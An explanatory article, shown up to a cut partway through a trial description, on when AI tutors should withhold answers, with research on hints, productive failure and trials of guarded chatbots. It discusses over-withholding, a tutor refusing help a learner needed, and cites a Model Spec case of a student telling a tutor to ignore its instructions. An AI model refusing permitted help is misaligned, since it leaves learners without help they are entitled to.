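# How a tutoring AI should decide when to withhold the answer

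## The choice between answering and holding back

An AI tutor is a program that teaches one learner at a time, through conversation or on-screen exercises. Most new ones run on a large language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and can usually solve the exercises they teach. The tutor must therefore decide many times in a lesson whether to give the answer, give part of it, or hold it back so that the learner does the work. Withholding means not giving an answer the tutor could give, in order to help the learner learn. It can be partial, and it can end soon afterwards with a release, when the tutor gives the answer after all.

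### One equation, four replies

Ines is in ninth grade and has the equation 2 + 3x = 20 in front of her. She added the 2 and the 3, wrote 5x = 20, and got x = 4. The tutor marked it wrong. It is late, there are six more problems on the sheet, and she types "just tell me the answer". A tutor could reasonably send back any of these:

- The answer: "x = 6."
- A worked solution to a similar problem: "For 4 + 5x = 19, subtract 4 from both sides to get 5x = 15, then divide by 5 to get x = 3. Yours goes the same way."
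- A hint: "The 3 multiplies the x, so you can't add it to the 2."
- A question back: "How did you get from 2 + 3x to 5x?"

Researchers have tried to rank replies like these by how much help they give. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions*, use a five-level scale that runs from minimal help through prompting, hinting and explaining to solving. Each higher level leaves less of the task for the learner. On that scale, the question back counts as prompting, the hint as hinting and "x = 6" as solving. The worked solution is probably explaining, because Ines still has to apply the method to her own equation. Pisan (2026), in *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer*, describes a programming tutor with an eight-rung hint ladder, an ordered set of help levels. The bottom rung only acknowledges and encourages, the top one shows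 the complete program, and a worked example on a different problem sits two rungs below the top.

The two orderings rank questions slightly differently. Lee and colleagues put prompting below hinting, while Pisan puts a leading question about the next step above a pointer to the relevant concept. Both are defensible, because a question can give away very little or nearly everything. "How did you get 5x?" leaves all the thinking to Ines, while "What do you get if you subtract 2 from both sides?" tells her what to do.

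### What she asks for, and what would help

Ines asks for a number, which is all she needs to finish this problem and the fastest way to do it. But the number won't correct her habit of adding the 2 to the 3. She can copy down x = 6, move on to 7 + 2x = 15, and write 9x = 15. What she asks for and what completes the task are the same here, but they differ from what would let her do the next task alone.

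Sometimes a learner asks for exactly what she needs. If Ines had solved the equation properly and only wanted to check her result, "x = 6" would be enough. A learner may also ask for a full explanation when a single number would do, or for a hint when she has never met the method and no hint could get her started.

Psychologists use the terms performance and learning to separate what a student can finish with help from what they can manage alone. Soderstrom and Bjork (2015), in *Learning Versus Performance*, define performance as the temporary ups and downs in behaviour or knowledge that an observer can measure during or right after practice, and learning as relatively permanent change that carries over to new situations. Either can occur without the other. In their example, a newcomer to a city who rides the same bus to work every day learns the route, but this shows only when they have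 to drive. Conversely, a student who crams the night before a test can do well and then forget the material. Yan, Greiff and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI*, use the cramming student to argue that better work produced with an AI tool shows better performance, but that learning can be judged only once the tool is taken away. The usual way to check is an unaided test, which the learner takes without the tutor. The distinction matters in practice because in at least one school trial, as Pisan recounts, an unrestricted chatbot raised practice scores and lowered scores on the later exam.

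### How older tutoring systems gave help

Software that decides how much to tell a learner is much older than language models. Intelligent tutoring systems, which date from the late 1960s, follow a learner's steps, keep an estimate of what the learner knows (the learner model) and adapt their help. *The Behavior of Tutoring Systems* (VanLehn, 2006) describes them all as two nested loops. The outer loop picks a task, and the inner loop runs once for each step the learner takes within it. For Ines, a step would be each line of algebra she enters.

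Inside that inner loop, the software mostly gives feedback on the step and hints about the next one. Andes, a physics tutor, turned a correct step green and an incorrect one red, and it gave a hint only when the student clicked a button to ask for one. The Algebra Cognitive Tutor also gave hints on request, but it added one unasked after two wrong steps in a row. SQL-Tutor, which taught database queries, gave no feedback or hints until the student submitted an answer.

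The hints came in a fixed sequence from vague to specific. VanLehn's example happens to use Ines's equation and mistake. The first hint is a question about whether adding 2 and 3 was appropriate. The second is that she has treated the expression as (2 + 3)x, and the third is the rule that multiplication comes before addition. In the remaining hints, she is told that she needs to get x by itself, then to subtract 2 from both sides, and finally to enter 3x = 20 − 2. This last one, the bottom-out hint, gives the answer to the step. LearnLab, a research centre for the science of learning, describes the controls in its reference entry *Hint sequence*. A button such as "Explain more" brings up the next hint, and "OK" returns the learner to the problem.

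A bottom-out hint gives away only one step of the problem, so Ines would still have to work out 20 − 2 and divide by 3. The systems were designed to give that hint to any student who kept clicking, though some made students wait for it or took off points for asking.

VanLehn reports a common wisdom about when to give hints that bears directly on Ines's message. The system should refuse a hint, even when the student asks for one, if the student could find the step by thinking hard enough. It should probably offer one, even when the student hasn't asked, if the student is guessing or about to waste time getting frustrated. Designers of tutoring software already distinguished between asking for help and needing it, but most systems simply gave hints on request because need is hard to judge.

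All of this took a lot of work. Someone first has to notice that students make this mistake, work out why, and write code that recognises it. To generate the six hints above, the software then has to fill text templates with seven items, including the two operations Ines confused, the unknown, the original equation and the corrected one.

### What language models changed

*Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) describes how much less work it now takes to build a tutor. Designers of the older systems wrote every rule by hand, whereas a developer can now get a fluent conversational tutor from a single prompt. The same model can produce any of the four replies to Ines in good prose, and can do so for equations and mistakes that no designer foresaw. An older system could give away only what its designers had put into it, so a physics tutor could not write a student's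 history essay.

The choice between answering and holding back matters most when the task is to make something. *LLM Support for Mathematical Problem Posing* (2026) looks at learners who write and revise their own mathematics problems. A language model can guide the revision or supply the revised wording. If it supplies the wording, its help may become part of the product that a teacher assesses. A teacher can check whether a learner can solve an equation by setting another one, but a finished essay or project is often the only evidence of what the learner can do.

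The other change is in the tutor's default reply. Designers programmed older tutors to start at the top of a hint sequence. A language model has no such order built in, and its general training pushes it towards giving the answer. Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, give two reasons. The text that models first learn from contains a great many questions followed directly by answers. Developers then train the models further on judgments of single replies, which favour whatever is helpful right away. As a reply to "just tell me the answer", "x = 6" looks better than "How did you get from 2 + 3x to 5x?" The question helps only if Ines answers it and sees her own mistake, two or three messages later, and a judgment of a single reply doesn't take those messages into account.

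Jurenka, Kunesch and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education*, observe that developers trained models to be "helpful" in a sense that may often be at odds with learning. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, make the same complaint about training models to answer questions directly.

An operator, meaning the school, teacher or company that sets up the tutor, can instruct it to withhold answers. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), an early statement of how the company wanted its models to behave, contains a case similar to Ines's. A developer tells the model to act as a mathematics tutor for a ninth-grader and to give hints, never the full solution. The student then tells the model to ignore its instructions and solve the problem. OpenAI's rule was that the developer's instruction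 takes precedence when the two conflict. That rule doesn't settle whether hints are what this student needs.

### The assistance dilemma

Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven named this problem the assistance dilemma in a 2007 review of experiments with Cognitive Tutors, the family of systems that includes the algebra tutor above. The dilemma is how a learning environment should balance giving information and assistance against withholding it so that students learn the most. Koedinger and Aleven considered it a basic open problem in the science of instruction.

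The choice is a dilemma because giving help and withholding it both have benefits and drawbacks, which LearnLab's *Assistance dilemma* sets out. Less help challenges students to build the knowledge themselves, but it may leave them floundering, frustrated and wasting time. More help can supply information they would never have come up with alone, but it may reduce their engagement or keep lasting memories from forming. If the tutor answers Ines with a question, she might discover that she grouped the terms wrongly, and she'd be likely to remember it. But she might also just reply "idk", since it's eleven at night and she has six problems to go.

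Macina and colleagues say more bluntly that a student given too much help learns nothing, because the tutor did the work. LearnLab's "may" is more accurate, because someone who has never seen an equation solved can learn a good deal from watching one solved, and withholding the answer won't teach her the method.

LearnLab also connects the dilemma to a long-running debate in education between supporters of direct instruction and basic-skills practice and those who favour discovery and student initiative. It expects neither side to be simply right. In its view, the best level of help depends on the goal of the lesson and on what the student already knows, and researchers should try to measure this dependence and eventually fit parameters to it. This approach is attractive, but it leaves out part of Ines's situation. *From Answer Generators to Reasoning Facilitators* (2026) argues that whether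 to add or remove friction in general is the wrong question for a language-model tutor. The tutor has to take homework pressure into account, because students under that pressure need both quick answers and an easy way to correct their reasoning at the exact step where it went wrong.

### Harmful content and exams

Language models also decline to answer for reasons unrelated to learning. A tutor may withhold "x = 6" to help a student learn, though the answer itself is harmless. When a model refuses to help someone plan an attack, it does so because the content is harmful, however hard the person has tried to work it out alone. OpenAI (2025), in a later version of its Model Spec, tells models to follow user and developer instructions except in specific categories that call for refusal or a safer partial answer, and ninth-grade algebra is not one of them. Pisan calls the tutor's position "refusal-under-knowledge":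 the tutor has the answer, the student knows this, and the tutor must hold back while staying warm and useful. The kind of flat refusal that suits a dangerous request would be poor teaching.

In an exam, the tutor withholds answers to keep the grade meaningful. A good hint does as much damage as the answer, perhaps more if it teaches well. In Pisan's system, an instructor can let the tutor show full solutions, but this setting doesn't apply to material in an ongoing exam, where the tutor gives almost no help. Graded homework is harder to classify because it is both practice and assessment.

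The Department for Education's *Generative AI*, a set of product safety standards for England updated in January 2026, covers filtering and cognitive development under separate headings, and places withholding answers under cognitive development. Connected by Data's *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations* (2026) reports that the department expects products not to give final answers, full solutions or complete worked examples by default. Read strictly, this would rule out the first two of the four replies to Ines, unless something in her situation justified an exception.

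### Giving too much and giving too little

A tutor can give too much help, doing work that the learner could have done and would have learned from. Macina and colleagues count it as handing over the solution when a tutor leaves the learner only trivial work, as a string of very leading questions can, as well as when the tutor states the answer outright. The opposite mistake is over-withholding, which means holding back when the answer or a fuller explanation would have served the learner better.

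Whether a reply gives away too much or too little depends on the student as well as the reply. "x = 6" is too much for Ines while she is still making her mistake. It would be the right reply if she had solved nine of these problems and wanted to check the tenth. If she had missed the week when the class learned to subtract from both sides, even the hint would be too little, and a tutor should probably offer at least the worked solution. The educators whom Jurenka and colleagues consulted advised against giving away solutions *prematurely*, which implies that there is a right time to give them.

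Designers have tended to guard against the first error, giving too much help, because language models make it by default. Pisan is unusual in also measuring excessive blocking as a failure, and ranks it as more harmful because students who are refused too often will go back to an unrestricted chatbot. Whether that ranking is right depends on how learners behave, but both errors are worth counting because both are easy to miss. If the tutor gives Ines too much help, she finishes the sheet with every answer correct, and the gaps in her understanding stay hidden until she takes a test unaided. A transcript in which the tutor helps too little can look like excellent teaching, full of patient questions, until she quits the session.

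## When effort before the answer helps a learner, and when it does not

A designer who has a tutoring AI withhold the answer expects the learner to gain more from working it out than from being told. Psychologists were testing that expectation in laboratories, classrooms and intelligent tutoring systems long before language models existed. It holds for some learners and some material, but in other cases the effort takes longer than reading a solution and teaches less.

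### Recalling and producing an answer

People tend to remember something better after recalling it than after rereading it. Roediger and Karpicke (2006), in *Test-Enhanced Learning*, had college students read a short passage and then either reread it or write down what they could remember. The rereaders recalled more of the passage after five minutes (81% against 75%) but less after a week (42% against 56%), so a teacher who tested students only at the end of the lesson would have chosen rereading. The students who wrote from memory never saw the passage again, so recalling it must have helped them.

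Producing an answer can help people remember it, even when it takes little effort. Slamecka and Graf (1978), in *The Generation Effect*, showed people pairs of related words. Sometimes people read both words, and sometimes they saw only the first letter of the second word and had to supply the rest. They remembered the words they had supplied better than the words they had read.

The psychologist Robert Bjork uses the term "desirable difficulties" for conditions that make practice slower or more error-prone but improve what the learner keeps. Examples include trying to recall an answer before seeing it, spreading practice over several days, and mixing different kinds of problem. To explain why these help, Bjork distinguishes how firmly a memory is stored from how easily a person can recall it at the moment. Rereading makes the memory easy to recall for a while, which feels like learning.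 Successfully recalling something that has become hard to recall strengthens the memory more.

A difficulty is desirable only if the learner can overcome it. The students in the recall experiment had read the passage minutes earlier. If Ines's teacher covered the order of operations last month, a question from the tutor may be enough to bring it back, but waiting won't help if Ines missed that lesson, because she has nothing to recall.

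### Failing before the lesson

Kapur and Roll (2023), in *Productive Failure*, describe a method in which students work on a problem that involves a new concept before getting a lesson on it. They usually fail to find the standard solution. Kapur, who developed the method, tested it on 133 ninth-graders at a public school in Singapore.

Some classes spent 40 minutes on a problem about three football strikers. Using each player's goals for twenty seasons, they had to invent a formula for how consistent he was. All three players had the same average and range, so the obvious measures couldn't distinguish them. Groups came up with about six solutions each, and none found the standard deviation. The teacher then compared their attempts, worked through the standard solution and set some practice problems. The other classes had the same teacher and four 50-minute periods, but they studied worked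 examples of the standard solution first and got the striker problem afterwards.

On a test the next day, the classes that had failed first did better on questions about why the formula works and about a related concept that nobody had taught them. They were no worse at calculating. Students who had produced more solutions also learned more.

Kapur and Roll's explanation is that attempting a problem shows students what a solution has to do. Suppose a student measures a player's consistency by adding up the changes from season to season, then notices that a longer career gives a bigger total. That student has a reason to care that the standard deviation divides by the number of seasons, while a student who is given the formula without trying the problem first sees the division as one more step to memorise.

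Kapur's study provides limited evidence because it covered one school, tested students the next day, and assigned whole classes to each method instead of individual students. Kapur and Roll summarise stronger evidence from a 2021 meta-analysis by Tanmay Sinha and Kapur, which pooled 166 comparisons with more than 12,000 participants. Students who tried problems before instruction scored 0.36 standard deviations higher on conceptual understanding and transfer than students who had instruction first, and they did no worse on procedures. That would put the average problem-first student at about the 64th percentile of the instruction-first group. In studies that followed Kapur's design closely, the advantage was as large as 0.58 standard deviations.

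### Why the lesson has to follow

Failure didn't produce these gains by itself. Kapur told Edutopia, an education website, that failing builds awareness and a desire to learn, but that a teacher or expert must then explain the problem and the solution.

*When Productive Failure Fails* (Sinha and Kapur, 2019) reports seven comparisons in which students who tried a problem before the lesson learned less than students who had the lesson first. The lesson didn't build on the students' own attempts in any of the seven, but it did in 23 of the 36 comparisons that favoured trying first. This suggests that building on the attempts matters, although trying first also worked in the other 13 comparisons without it. The seven failures also had no group work, so the counts can't show which omission mattered. Kapur developed the method, which is a reason for caution about the finding that its failures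 were poor versions of it.

Still, it is hard to dispute that an explanation must follow the learner's attempts, because students in Kapur's classes always got the full solution in the end. These studies don't support a tutor that asks question after question and never explains.

Guidance during the attempt seems to matter less. *From problem-solving to sensemaking* (2021), a meta-analysis of 118 comparisons between ways of preparing students for a lesson, found no significant difference between guided and unguided problem solving (a gap of 0.08 standard deviations). A hint during the attempt therefore probably won't undo the benefit of trying, if a proper explanation follows.

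The attempt needs some connection to the idea being taught. Sinha and Kapur point to memory experiments with word pairs, in which a wrong guess helped people remember the right word if the two were related in meaning. Guesses based on rhyme or spelling didn't help in the same way. By analogy, Ines's x = 4 is a useful mistake because she got it by applying a rule she believes in, and a correction can show her where the rule goes wrong. If she just typed 5, then 7, then 8 until the tutor accepted one, there would be no rule to correct.

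### Worked examples for beginners

In many experiments, beginners learn more from studying a solution than from looking for one. Cognitive load theory, the usual explanation, starts from the fact that people can hold only a few things in mind at once. A beginner solving an equation has to keep track of the current step, the goal and the moves that might lead from one to the other. *Assistance Dilemma* (Miwa, Terai and colleagues, 2012) describes two activities that compete for this capacity: doing the task, and building the general knowledge that the task is supposed to teach. A worked example does most of the task for the learner, which leaves more capacity for building that knowledge.

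Sweller and Cooper (1985) tested the use of worked examples in school algebra in *The Use of Worked Examples as a Substitute for Problem Solving in Learning Algebra*. Some students studied worked examples, each followed by a similar problem to solve, while others solved all the problems themselves. The students with examples finished practice faster and later solved similar problems more quickly and with fewer errors, but the advantage didn't carry over to problems with a different structure. This limit may not matter much for a student with six more equations of the same form to do.

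*Exploring the assistance dilemma* (McLaren, van Gog and colleagues, 2014) compared four kinds of material, from full worked examples to problems without help. Worked examples were the most efficient in time and mental effort. This is a strong argument for giving more help, because a student who learns the same amount in less time can spend the time saved on something else.

### When the last hint serves as a worked example

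Students can also make their own worked examples by clicking straight through to a tutor's last hint. Designers have often treated this as cheating. EdSurge's *When Asking for Help Hurts Learning* (2015) describes a program that sorted students' actions in a Cognitive Tutor and labelled requests for more hints "help abuse" when students hadn't taken time to think about the previous ones.

Shih, Koedinger and Scheines (2008), in *A Response Time Model for Bottom-Out Hints as Worked Examples*, suspected that some of these students were learning. They used logs from 39 students working with a geometry tutor whose last hint gave the answer, so that students only had to type it in. If students studied that hint as an example, those who thought about it for longer should have learned more.

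The logs recorded when students clicked and typed, but not what they were thinking about, so the researchers estimated thinking time in two parts. They estimated the time before the student entered the answer by taking the delay after the hint and subtracting the student's fastest typing time, about a second. They estimated the time afterwards by measuring how much longer than usual the student took over the next step, assuming the student spent the extra seconds reflecting on the last one.

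Among 18 students using the ordinary version of the tutor, the estimate correlated at 0.48 with learning gains. Total time on task correlated at only 0.23, so longer working time doesn't seem to fully explain the result. Another 19 students used a version that prompted them to justify each correct answer, which let the researchers measure reflection more directly. In that group, the correlation was 0.41.

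The groups were small, and with 18 students, a correlation of 0.48 is compatible with a true value anywhere from almost zero to nearly 0.8. More careful students may also think longer about hints and learn more, without the thinking causing the learning. Asking students for justifications didn't, on average, make them spend longer on the hints, so a tutor can't count on a added question to get students to think longer about them.

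Even so, the study weakens the idea that the last hint is always wasted. If Ines reads "enter 3x = 20 − 2" and asks herself where the 5x went, she is studying an example, but if she copies it and moves on, she has learned very little.

### What the learner already knows

Support that helps a beginner can lose its value for a more advanced learner, or even do harm. This is known as the expertise reversal effect. The Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* explains it through working memory. Strong support reduces the load on a learner who knows little, but an advanced student who has to read an explanation must check it against a method they already have, which takes up attention they could have spent on the problem.

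*The expertise reversal effect concerning instructional explanations* (2012) reports an especially useful experiment, because the researchers created the difference in knowledge themselves. In it, 93 students read an introduction to statistical data analysis and then used a computer program on the subject. At random, some got an introduction with extra examples and illustrations, which made them the "experts", and some got a program with added explanations. On the transfer test, but not the retention test, the benefit of the explanations depended on which introduction a student had read.

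Learning & the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All* summarises a meta-analysis by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod that covered 60 studies and almost 6,000 participants. Students with little prior knowledge learned about half a standard deviation more with high support than with low support, while students with a lot of prior knowledge learned more with low support. McLaren and colleagues looked for this effect when they compared four materials, but found no sign that prior knowledge changed which one worked best, a result they called somewhat surprising.

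The right amount of help from a tutor can change even for the same student, perhaps within one evening. Ines may need a full example for her second equation and no help with her sixth.

### Confusion that clears up and confusion that doesn't

Making a student struggle usually means confusing them for a while. D'Mello and Graesser (2014) studied what happens next in *Confusion and its dynamics during device comprehension with breakdown scenarios*. People read illustrated texts about everyday devices, such as an electric bell, and then had to think about a fault in the device. In the bell's case, someone rings it and it gives a short ding, then goes silent. The faults confused people more than a control task that asked them to concentrate on the device's main parts.

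People who partly resolved their confusion did better on later tests of what they knew about the devices than those who stayed confused, even after the researchers controlled for scholastic aptitude, engagement and frustration. The difference was larger among the people the fault had confused most.

Overall, though, people learned no more from the faults than from the control task, which counts against the idea that confusion is good in itself. The researchers also couldn't randomly assign people to resolve their confusion, so resolving it may partly reflect a better understanding of the device to begin with. Plausibly, a contradiction makes people search for an explanation, and they learn when they find one.

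*A Framework for Learning From Erroneous Examples and Meta-Analysis of Empirical Research* (2025) covers studies in which students look at other people's incorrect solutions. Students learned more when the materials explained the error or prompted them to explain it themselves than when the materials did neither.

The tutor can easily create useful confusion by asking Ines to put x = 4 back into the equation, which gives 2 + 12 = 14 and not 20. She can then see for herself that something is wrong. Whether this helps depends on what happens in the next two minutes. If she can't find the mistake and the tutor just says "look again", she will have learned only that she is wrong.

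### Do productive failure and worked examples contradict each other?

Kapur's results seem to support giving learners problems before solutions, while Sweller's seem to support the reverse. Lee and Anderson (2013), in *Student Learning*, call the wider argument about guidance "seemingly unending". Much of the conflict disappears when we look closely at what the experiments measured.

The studies of productive failure and of worked examples mostly measured different kinds of knowledge. Failing first helps learners understand a concept and apply it to new problems. Kapur and Roll say it is no better than direct instruction for procedural fluency, such as manipulating algebraic variables, which is what Ines's homework consists of. Sweller and Cooper found that worked examples helped learners solve further problems of the same form. Kapur and Roll also advise teachers to save productive failure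 for three to five big ideas in a semester.

Ines's sheet involves both a procedure and a concept. The procedure is subtracting 2 and dividing by 3, which an example would teach quickly. The concept is that 3x means three times an unknown number, so the 3 can't be added to the 2. Some effort on that before seeing the answer may well help Ines. A tutor could reasonably withhold the answer on that one point and help freely with everything else.

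Novices also differ in how much relevant knowledge they have. The Singapore students had never encountered the standard deviation, but they knew about averages and graphs and had some idea of what a consistent player looks like, so they could make progress and judge their own attempts. A student with no relevant knowledge can only guess. Age probably matters for a similar reason. Kapur and Roll report better results from secondary school onwards and suggest that older students are better at analysing their own solutions.

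The method reportedly works across ability groups when teachers carry it out well. However, one experiment complicates any simple rule about prior knowledge. In *Preparatory effects of problem solving versus studying examples prior to instruction* (2021), some students tried a problem before a lesson and others watched someone else try and fail from start to finish. Among the watchers, students with more prior knowledge gained more conceptual knowledge from the lesson, but prior knowledge made no difference to test scores among those who tried the problem themselves.

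The last difference is what comes afterwards, and it matters most for a tutor. Both methods give students the complete solution and differ only in when they give it. Kapur's students waited 40 minutes, and then a teacher discussed their attempts with them. At eleven at night, Ines has only the tutor. If it doesn't explain the solution, nobody will until the next day at the earliest, and by then the class may have moved on.

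### A chemistry experiment with three levels of help

If too little help and too much help both hurt learning, some amount in between should work best. Borek, McLaren and colleagues (2009), in *How Much Assistance is Helpful to Students in Discovery Learning?*, tested this with 87 undergraduates in a virtual chemistry laboratory. The students had to mix two solutions so that the reaction would reach a set temperature, which required discovering that the rise in temperature is proportional to the concentration of the solutions.

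One group got no hints and was told only whether their final answer was right. Another could ask for hints at three levels, and got an error message if they went far off track. The software gave the remaining students an instruction before every step and required them to follow it, even if they had found a different correct route.

On later conceptual questions, the group with hints on request scored 0.62 out of 1, the group with instructions 0.54 and the group without hints 0.47. On standard exercises, the three groups scored almost the same, at 0.63, 0.60 and 0.62 respectively. Borek and colleagues concluded that hints on request, the middle level of help, gave the best balance.

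The result fits the theory, but it is weaker than it looks. Technical problems removed 63 of the 150 students, all from the two groups with more help, leaving only 16 in the middle group. The paper gives a p-value of .007 for the difference on conceptual questions, but the test statistic printed next to it corresponds to about .027, which is still significant but less convincing. When the researchers split the students by pretest score, the advantage was significant only in the higher-scoring half. The whole session lasted an hour, and the students took no later test.

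### The assistance formula

"Somewhere in the middle" is not much use to a designer who has to decide about one student and one step. Koedinger, Pavlik, McLaren and Aleven (2008) proposed a way to calculate it in *Is it Better to Give than to Receive?* Pavlik and Koedinger, in *Generalizing the Assistance Formula across multiple dimensions of instructional assistance*, write it like this:

L = [P × Sb + (1 − P) × Fb] / [P × Sc + (1 − P) × Fc]

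P is the chance that the learner succeeds. Sb and Fb are the learning benefits of success and failure, and Sc and Fc are their costs, which can be measured in minutes. The numerator is the expected learning from an attempt and the denominator is the expected time it takes, so L is learning per minute. Time belongs in the formula because a student who spends ten minutes stuck on one equation can't spend those minutes on the next three.

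The formula also explains why a middle level of difficulty can be best. For example, after a longer gap between practice sessions, a successful recall does more good, but the student is less likely to succeed. As the gap grows, learning per minute first rises and then falls. Pavlik and Koedinger already had a working model for this case, but for most other kinds of help they offered the formula as a hypothesis.

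Here is how it would work for Ines, with purely illustrative numbers. Finding the step herself is worth 10 units of learning and takes 1 minute. Trying and failing is worth 3 units and takes 3 minutes. Studying a worked answer is worth 4 units and takes 1.5 minutes, which comes to about 2.67 units per minute. If the tutor holds back, she can expect

(10P + 3(1 − P)) / (P + 3(1 − P)) = (3 + 7P) / (3 − 2P)

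units per minute. With a 20% chance of success that is about 1.7, so the tutor should show her the worked answer. With a 70% chance it is about 4.9, and the tutor should let her try. The two options are equal when 3(3 + 7P) = 8(3 − 2P), or 37P = 15. Holding back therefore wins when her chance of success is above about 0.41.

That threshold moves a long way when the assumptions change. Each row below changes one thing and leaves the other illustrative numbers alone.

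| Change | Holding back wins above |
|---|---|
| None | 0.41 |
| A failed attempt takes 6 minutes | 0.64 |
| A failed attempt is worth only 1, because nobody explains the mistake | 0.49 |
| The worked answer is worth 6, because she studies it | 0.60 |
| The worked answer is worth 2, because she copies it | 0.10 |
| Time doesn't matter, only learning per problem | 0.14 |

Whether the tutor should withhold the worked answer depends most on what Ines will do with it. If she'll study it, the tutor should withhold it only when she is more likely than not to succeed on her own. If she'll just copy it, almost any attempt is better than seeing it. Shih and colleagues tried to detect this difference from a few seconds of hesitation.

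In the Singapore study of productive failure, students who attempted the problem before the lesson learned more than those taught first, with the same total teaching time, even though no group found the standard deviation. P was therefore zero, and on the illustrative numbers a certain failure is worth only 1 unit per minute. The calculation undervalues such attempts unless the benefit of failing includes what students learn from the lesson afterward. A tutor that counted only what a student learns before the next hint would give up on these problems too early.

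The formula also needs a value for P, the student's chance of success, which is difficult to estimate from a few lines of chat. Even with a perfect estimate, the formula would count only minutes and leave out how the student feels, which could determine whether they come back. In the chemistry experiment, a student without hints wrote "It makes me feel really stupid", and one with step-by-step instructions compared the session to "communist chemistry".

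The formula, used one step at a time, also leaves out habits. If Ines gets a worked answer whenever she asks, she may stop trying, and her chance of solving the next equation alone will fall for reasons unrelated to algebra. If the tutor makes her struggle whenever her chances are above 0.41, she may paste the whole sheet into another chatbot. Either habit could harm her learning more than getting this one step right helped it.

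## Trials of AI tutors that hold back answers

A trial can capture habits like these, which a calculation about one step can't, if learners use a tutor for a while and are then tested without it. Researchers have run a fair number of trials with language-model tutors, but few test withholding directly, and sound trials of any kind of educational AI are scarce. Education Week reported in *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple* (November 2026) that only 52 of the 1,686 papers in a Stanford review could test cause and effect. In those studies, students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, though neither use helped consistently.

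A trial's result also depends heavily on what the comparison group used. A tutor that withholds answers may lead to better results than a chatbot that gives them, but no better than a textbook.

### Guarded tutors and open chatbots

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports the best-known trial, in which about 1,000 high-school mathematics students in Turkey practised in one of three ways. Some had only their textbook and notes. Some could also chat freely with GPT-4, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The rest had a guarded tutor, which is a language model instructed or built to guide students without giving them solutions. All the students then took an exam without AI.

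According to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*, students with the open chatbot solved 48% more practice problems correctly than students with a textbook and no AI, and students with the guarded tutor solved 127% more. On the exam, the open-chatbot group scored 17% lower than the textbook group, while the guarded-tutor group did about as well as the textbook group.

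People cite this trial both for and against guarded tutors, and both readings are fair. The guarded tutor prevented the decline in unaided performance seen with the open chatbot. But although it more than doubled practice scores compared with no AI, it didn't measurably improve what students could do on their own.

Why it added nothing is unclear. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) suggests that students may have disengaged once they realised the tutor wouldn't give them answers. That is possible, but the students more than doubled their practice scores, so they presumably kept using the tutor. Alternatively, the hints may have been so leading that students had little left to think about.

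The trial also doesn't isolate the effect of withholding answers. The guarded version worked under teacher-guided conditions and limits, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, so teachers' guidance may explain some of the difference in results between it and the open chatbot.

A later trial of a similar tool had a much better result. *Is ChatGPT a Boon or a Bane for Learning?* (Li, Liu and Ye, 2026) covers 583 students in 12 university analytics courses. Humanitarians AI's *The Answer Machine*, a review of the paper, gives the main figures. Students with standard ChatGPT scored 7.14 points higher in practice than students with a search engine, but 4.18 points lower on a pen-and-paper exam. A third group used the same model with a prompt of about 200 words, which included instructions to break problems down, supply background knowledge and withhold the final answer.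 On the exam, that group scored 9.23 points higher than the search-engine group and 13.41 points higher than the standard ChatGPT group. The benefit remained in a test some weeks later.

This comparison comes closer to testing withholding than the Turkish trial did, because the two chatbots differed only in their prompts. But the prompts differed in several ways, and no group had a chatbot that broke the problem down and then gave the answer. Students with the guided version also spent about half a minute (49%) longer on each problem. The guided version helped most when students already knew the course material fairly well, which fits the expertise reversal effect.

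### Two trials that found no difference

Bassner and colleagues (2026) compared the same three options in an introductory programming course at the Technical University of Munich. Students had 90 minutes for an exercise in which several parts of a program had to add up numbers at the same time. Some had ChatGPT, some had a hint-giving tutor called Iris, and some had no AI. *Study Results*, a page on Iris' website, reports average scores of 72% with ChatGPT, 58% with Iris and 30% without AI.

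All three groups then improved on a knowledge test, with no significant difference between them. They also did not differ significantly on a test of understanding code. Students who could ask for the solution seem to have learned about as much as students who got hints, which counts against the idea that giving answers always does harm. The results count equally against the idea that hints teach more than struggling alone.

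The researchers did find that Iris motivated students more than no AI, while ChatGPT's smaller advantage over no AI fell just short of significance. But the direct comparison between Iris and ChatGPT showed no significant difference, so these results aren't evidence that hints motivate students more than answers do. Students also found ChatGPT easier to use and rated its feedback as more helpful.

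Blasco and Charisi, in *The Impact of Large Language Models on Students*, studied 122 pupils at two high schools. Half did a series of school exercises with a "Socratic" chatbot, which guided them with questions, and half with one that answered directly. The Socratic chatbot drew pupils into longer exchanges, but it didn't significantly improve their test scores, and more pupils found it unhelpful. Neither chatbot seems to have had much lasting effect, since pupils in both groups had trouble applying what they had learned to new situations once the researchers took the AI away.

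In a separate task, the same pupils guessed the value of the coins in a jar with the help of an AI estimate. EU Policy Lab's *When AI meets the classroom* (2025) reports that pupils who also saw the reasoning behind the estimate did better than those who saw only the number. This suggests that people make better use of an answer when they also see the reasoning behind it. It doesn't show that the pupils learned anything, since they could see the AI's estimate as they guessed.

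Neither null result rules out a useful effect. Blasco and Charisi had about 60 pupils in each group, and the Munich trial had 275 students after quality checks removed 177 of the original 452. By a rough calculation, trials of this size have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations, and they would often miss a difference half that size. The removals in Munich may also have biased the comparison, because random assignment keeps groups comparable only if similar students are removed from each.

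### Guided correction after a mistake

In all of these trials, students could talk to a chatbot while they worked. In *Turning Errors into Successes* (Asher, Cao and Carvalho, 2026), people had to answer first. The participants were 400 American adults, recruited online, who had just failed to write an equation for a fence along a river. They then worked on three similar problems. In one, a dog daycare has 500 feet of fencing for a rectangular yard, and a side of length x has a 10-foot gate that needs no fence. The correct equation is 2x + 2y − 10 = 500.

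After each submission, participants got one of four kinds of feedback:

- the correct equation;
- the correct equation with a prewritten explanation and a diagram;
- all of that, plus two or three sentences from a language model about their own mistake;
- a chat with a language-model tutor, which had instructions to withhold the answer and ask guiding questions.

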